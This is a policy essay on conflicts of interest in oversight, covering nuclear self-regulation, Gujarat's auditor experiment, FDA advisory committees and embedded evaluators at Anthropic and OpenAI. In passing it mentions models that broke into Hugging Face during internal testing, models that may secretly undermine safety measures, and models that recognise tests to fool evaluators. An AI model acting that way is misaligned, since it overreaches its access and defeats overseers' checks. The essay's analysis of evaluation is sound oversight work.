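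Members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) have no stake in audit firms, but that does not protect them from politicians. A new administration can replace them and shrink the board's budget within a year. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), by contrast, gets its money from the utilities that chose to create it.

### An INPO for AI

Trout wants AI companies to build something like INPO and NEIL before they have an accident like Three Mile Island. He works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund his research. He proposes a law requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer that they own together. The insurer would inspect its members and charge higher premiums to those with poor safety. The law would forbid a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns.

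He gives two reasons why developers need to police one another. One is that a careless company keeps all the benefit of cutting corners while the whole industry shares the backlash, as in the invented example of the utility that neglects training. The other is the unilateralist's curse, which would apply even if every developer were altruistic. Suppose five developers each consider releasing the same dangerous technology, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 41%. Requiring developers to exchange information might solve this problem, but taking away their equity would not.

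The nuclear precedent fits AI in some ways, since there are only a few leading developers and a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all of them. But King and Lenox summarise Rees as saying that regulation had limited competition between the utilities. A household near Peach Bottom could hardly switch to a safer reactor, whereas a business can switch AI models quickly. If an accident at one developer would cost a rival $2 billion through new rules but bring in $3 billion from new customers, the rival has no financial reason to prevent the accident.

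The rival would also gain from blocking a safe model. INPO's inspectors had no such motive, and an AI body run by competitors would need rules to stop members from using safety as a pretext. Antitrust law makes companies wary of penalising each other. Trout thinks a government mandate could protect them when they cooperate on safety, though it would not make their judgements fair.

Access to information would be another difficulty. The National Commission reported a concern that oil companies would not want rivals to see their drilling technology, and AI developers have at least as much proprietary technology to protect. An AI body could hire its own inspectors, as the PCAOB does, instead of borrowing them from competitors. But it would have to match the salaries of some of the best-paid engineers in the world, or accept that many of its inspectors would hope for jobs at the companies they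 inspect.

Inspectors would also have less to measure. INPO can count emergency shutdowns and radiation doses, but AI companies have not agreed on which tests show that a model is safe. Trout accepts that insurers would struggle to estimate risks with so little data on accidents, but argues that they would at least pay attention to catastrophes, which optimistic founders tend to neglect. However, he estimates that commercial insurers can cover at most about $20 billion, which would limit their own losses. A mutual would have no additional financial reason to prevent losses above its cover.

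The biggest gap when Trout wrote in December 2025 was that no American agency licensed AI models as the NRC licenses reactors. The companies have a voluntary body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. Without penalties or an informed outsider, it has more in common with Responsible Care in the 1990s than with INPO. An insurance mandate would create a penalty, since a developer that no insurer would cover could not operate legally.

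*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes several competing private bodies, each of which would set standards for AI companies and audit them. Companies that joined one would get some protection from lawsuits. Ball hopes competition will lead these bodies to invent better methods of oversight, including some that use AI. But developers would choose which body to join, so a strict body could lose members to a lenient one. NEIL would have to pay for an accident at a plant it had rated too leniently, whereas it is not clear that one of Ball's bodies would lose anything comparable. The government could withdraw a lax body's licence, but it would need enough expertise of its own to notice the problem before an accident happened.

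## Advisers and auditors paid by those they judge

American companies still choose and pay their own auditors, although Congress created an overseer for audit firms in 2002. An auditor has a financial stake even if she owns no shares in her client, because a client who dislikes her report can hire someone else next year. Some of the outside evaluators who test AI models refuse the companies' money, but all of them need the companies to give them access.

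### The Gujarat experiment

The best causal evidence on auditors' incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its High Court has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. The factories hired and paid the auditors, who were supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the air and wastewater. An audit firm could work for the same factory for only three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and doing one properly at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

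Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 factories around the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half the factories and randomly assigned each one an auditor it had to accept. A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

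The other factories kept the old system. Towards the end of the second year, the engineers rechecked some of them too. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from their boilers, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |
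| Particulate readings that auditors placed just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that engineers found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Audit firms that worked under both the old and new rules at the same time reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms.

The factories also polluted less under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the proportion of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because of how the regulator responded to violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities less than 10% of the time when a factory slightly exceeded a limit, but more than 70% of the time when the reading was over ten times the limit. Part of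 the measured difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, since capping the most extreme 1% of readings cut the estimated reduction by almost half.

### A stake in being accurate

The new system took the power to hire and pay auditors away from the factories, but the auditors still had a financial stake, now in accuracy. When the bonuses began, the pollution levels in their reports jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, interrupting a steady decline. All the auditors in the new system became eligible for bonuses at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump, though the timing fits.

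Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test the four changes separately, and they doubted that any of them would do much alone. A better-paid auditor could pocket the extra money if there was no chance of anyone checking her work. If factories could still pick their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even if engineers repeated some of the readings. Random assignment would not help much if the fee was too low to pay for the samples. The experiment is strong evidence for making all four changes together, but only weak evidence for removing the conflict of interest by itself.

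In Gujarat, the same firms filed more accurate reports as soon as the rules changed, so much of the false reporting was probably deliberate. An auditor knows whether she took a sample of the wastewater. Bias can also be unintentional, and some psychologists doubt that an auditor who is close to a client can be impartial even if she tries. An AI evaluator who has to decide whether a model's odd behaviour is a sign of deception could more easily fool herself, and a bonus for accuracy would help less.

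A bonus for accuracy also requires someone to know the right answer. The engineers in Gujarat could check a reading by returning to the same chimney with the same equipment. A second AI evaluator could repeat a random sample of the first one's tests, which would catch careless or invented results. But if the model could recognise that it was being tested, both evaluators might reach the same wrong answer.

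### Drug advisers with ties to drug companies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a committee of outside experts to vote on a new drug before deciding whether to approve it. Drug companies pay many of these experts as consultants or fund their research, and some own shares in the companies. These advisers have less to fear from a company than Gujarat's auditors did, because the FDA chooses them.

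Peter Lurie of the consumer group Public Citizen and his colleagues examined the drug committees' meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting member or consultant disclosed a conflict of interest, but only 1% of committee members recused themselves. When Lurie's team recounted the votes without the people who had conflicts, support for the drug usually shrank, but the majority decision didn't change at any meeting. ERG, a research firm, also used Lurie's data in an analysis of conflicts and voting that the FDA commissioned.

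The recount is only partly reassuring, because it can't remove the conflicted members' influence on how others voted. Suppose a committee supports a drug by 12 votes to 3, and four of the 12 have ties to its maker. Without those four, the vote is 8 to 3, and a majority still supports the drug. But if they persuaded three of the other eight during the discussion, the committee would have voted 6 to 5 against the drug without them.

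A larger study found that the kind of tie matters. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Compared with members without ties, those whose only financial tie was to the company seeking approval had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favour, and those who sat on its advisory board and no other had about five times the odds. If members without ties sided with the company half the time, these two groups would do so 60% and 83% of the time. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias.

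The difference has several possible explanations. A consultant to one company gains if its drug succeeds, but one who also consults for its rivals may lose as much as she gains. An expert whom many companies want can also risk annoying one of them. Advisory board members meet regularly with a company's scientists and may come to feel like part of the team, whatever they are paid. Companies may also invite people onto their boards because those people already believe in their drugs. The voting records don't show which of these explanations are correct.

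*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026) reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence that members' conflicts affect their votes. The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who speak at the meetings. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Drug companies sometimes pay for speakers' travel and lodging, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. A company has reason to bring patients who like its drug, so much of the gap may come from who was invited. The FDA screens committee members for conflicts but has less control over who speaks.

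### Finding experts without ties

A common objection to strict rules on financial ties is that the people with ties are also the people who know most. Kyle and Camara note in *Experts and Financial Ties* that people with links to industry may also have relevant expertise. A report from the Searle Civil Justice Institute cites commentators inside and outside the FDA who fear that excluding such people would lead to worse decisions.

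GAO's figures suggest that the FDA can usually manage without advisers who have financial conflicts. For 17 meetings on opioids and other painkillers between June 2018 and May 2025, it sent 496 invitations to committee members. Members had to stand aside, or chose to, 15 times. The FDA can grant a waiver to a member with a financial conflict if the member's expertise is needed or the interest is small. It granted only one, to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of shares in two competing firms, less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate.

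Experts without conflicts are harder to find in some fields. Over roughly the same period, the FDA gave 24 waivers to members of its cancer drug committee, while nine of its other drug committees needed none. Cancer specialists often work on company-funded trials, so presumably fewer of them are free of company ties. The figures do not show whether the members without conflicts were as good as the experts they replaced.

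In 2007 Congress capped the number of waivers the FDA could give, and researchers linked the cap to a fall in waivers from late 2008. Congress removed the cap in 2012, but from 2015 to 2024 the FDA never gave waivers to more than about 4% of participants in a year. So a legal limit isn't the only thing that keeps waivers rare.

The effect on vacancies is harder to judge. Citeline's *US FDA Advisory Committee Reboot (Part II)* reports that the FDA's drug centre still struggles to seat the right experts, and discusses whether the agency should exclude one of the world's few experts on a rare disease because she helped to run a trial. Excluding her may leave the seat empty or give it to someone who knows less, and a count of vacancies would include only the first case. Seats can also stay empty because the agency appoints people slowly.

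Strict rules on personal finances can also miss an institutional stake. The committees include patient and consumer representatives, some of whom are active in advocacy groups that drug companies fund. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has paid less attention to these ties than to its scientists' ties.

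Frontier AI is probably more like cancer research than pain relief, because many of the people who can judge a new model have worked at one of the leading companies, and some may still own its shares. The FDA's waivers are a sensible way to handle such people, because the agency has to publish the member's financial interest and its reasons for allowing it at least 15 days before the meeting. But GAO found that in 2019 the FDA withdrew its guidance on how it judges financial conflicts and has not replaced it, so outsiders who read a waiver don't know what standard the agency applied.

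### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to Anthropic, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI.

Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the six employees equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. METR will publish its assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. It also says that, to be independent, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

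The other evaluators Anthropic named are SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. They get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish. Accenture helps its clients adopt Claude through a commercial partnership with Anthropic, so it could lose business if a harsh assessment damaged the relationship or deterred customers. That business would be a small part of Accenture's revenue, which may be why Anthropic does not regard the firm as dependent.

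OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November. JRJ's *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026), a Chinese report, describes how they divide the work:

| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, for unusual behaviour that internal tests and monitoring may have missed |
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers or try to undermine safety measures |
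| Goodfire | Signals inside the models during training |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation |

The assessors have different financial interests. Transluce is a nonprofit and takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Apollo Research offers a monitoring product that AI developers might buy. Goodfire is a company whose investors include Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Goodfire will also help OpenAI improve its models, so it may judge work it contributed to.

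Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited reasoning and a large number of records from earlier tests. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. OpenAI must also approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

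Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. This restriction is serious because the models that broke into Hugging Face in July were ones OpenAI was testing internally, and Transluce could not tell the public if it found a similar danger in an unreleased model.

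It could tell OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, however. The committee will receive the unredacted report, and Transluce can bring disputes over access directly to the committee. These terms address one of the committee's main weaknesses, its reliance on management for information. The committee can also halt a release, so it could act somewhat as Gujarat's regulator did with the factories, if it is willing to act on what it reads.

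Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose credible partners but appears to be retreating from that promise. The retreat may be temporary, since Transluce expects broader access for a second assessment in early 2027. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot that is already longer. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and will have the right to explain publicly what limited its work.

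### What METR could find and what it could publish

METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports for about a year before its staff moved in, which gives some evidence of what an outsider can achieve. The reports set out Anthropic's case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR issued *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the second version of one review, to cover changes that Anthropic was planning to make to the report. The reviewers had read five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of their questions.

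In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

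The public statement was not false, but the public could not have known how close it came to being false, and an employee who knew might not have felt free to say so. METR pointed this out while relying on Anthropic for access, which is good evidence that an evaluator in this position can still criticise the company.

METR judged in a separate assessment in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier pace on well-specified tasks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up, so readers could not check most of METR's reasons.

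Redactions removed less from earlier reviews. METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report by Anthropic and found the company's redactions justified on balance, though METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to a checklist of assumptions on which the safety case depended. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

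A statement like this lets readers discount a report when the missing evidence matters. But the trend is worrying, because evidence about how quickly a company is automating its own research is valuable to competitors for the same reason it alarms everyone else. So a company will often have the strongest legitimate case for redaction when the public most needs to know. Readers also can't tell whether a redacted passage would have helped a competitor or embarrassed Anthropic. METR can tell, and in a March 2026 review it judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, but it can't show readers the passages.

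### Money and access

An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still depend on it for access. METR could compare the two versions of the August report only because Anthropic showed it the private one, and an organisation that exists to evaluate frontier models can do little if no company lets it see them. Its staff may not lose any income when a company shuts them out, but their work suffers.

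| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The factory | The researchers, at random | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Who pays? | The factory | A central pool | Anthropic's test rules out financial dependence on the company | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
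| Who can refuse to have the same evaluator again? | The factory | Nobody at the factory | Anthropic | OpenAI |

The AI arrangements resemble Gujarat's new system in how evaluators are paid, but its old system in how they are chosen. Choosing evaluators this way can cause problems even if no evaluator ever softens a report. Suppose ten evaluators start work at AI companies, five strict and five lenient, and none changes. Each year, the companies renew the access of 90% of the lenient ones and 50% of the strict ones. After three renewals, about 85% of those who remain will be lenient. The companies need not intend this, because a manager may find the lenient evaluators more reasonable to work with.

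*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and partly because METR's staff are too close to the people they assess. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

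The point about authority is right, because Anthropic could send METR's staff home and a bank could not do that to its supervisors. But doing so would hurt Anthropic's reputation, since it has publicly promised this access and METR could tell everyone that the access had ended. METR's criticism of the August report, which came after Gyges wrote, also counts against the view that friendship makes METR useless. That criticism is weaker evidence of what would happen if METR's findings threatened to stop a release worth billions of dollars.

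METR works with several companies, which gives it some protection against favouring any one of them. If Anthropic shut it out, it could carry on at OpenAI, much as a drug adviser with many clients can risk losing one. Having several clients does less to protect METR from views that people at all the leading companies share, such as the belief that building more powerful models is worth the risk.

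Evaluators' dependence on AI companies for money is easier to remove than their dependence on them for access. Donors or an industry levy could pay evaluators, as the central pool did in Gujarat. A company could reduce the dependence on access by guaranteeing an evaluator's place for several years or letting someone else choose the evaluator. OpenAI's committee could make that choice, and so could Anthropic's trustees, who have no financial stake in the answer. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face is in early talks to evaluate Anthropic's models.

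Gujarat's factories accepted auditors they had not chosen because the state's regulator wrote to them requiring it. Anthropic and other companies have pledged under a White House accord to work with independent evaluators, but so far Anthropic and OpenAI have each picked their own evaluators.
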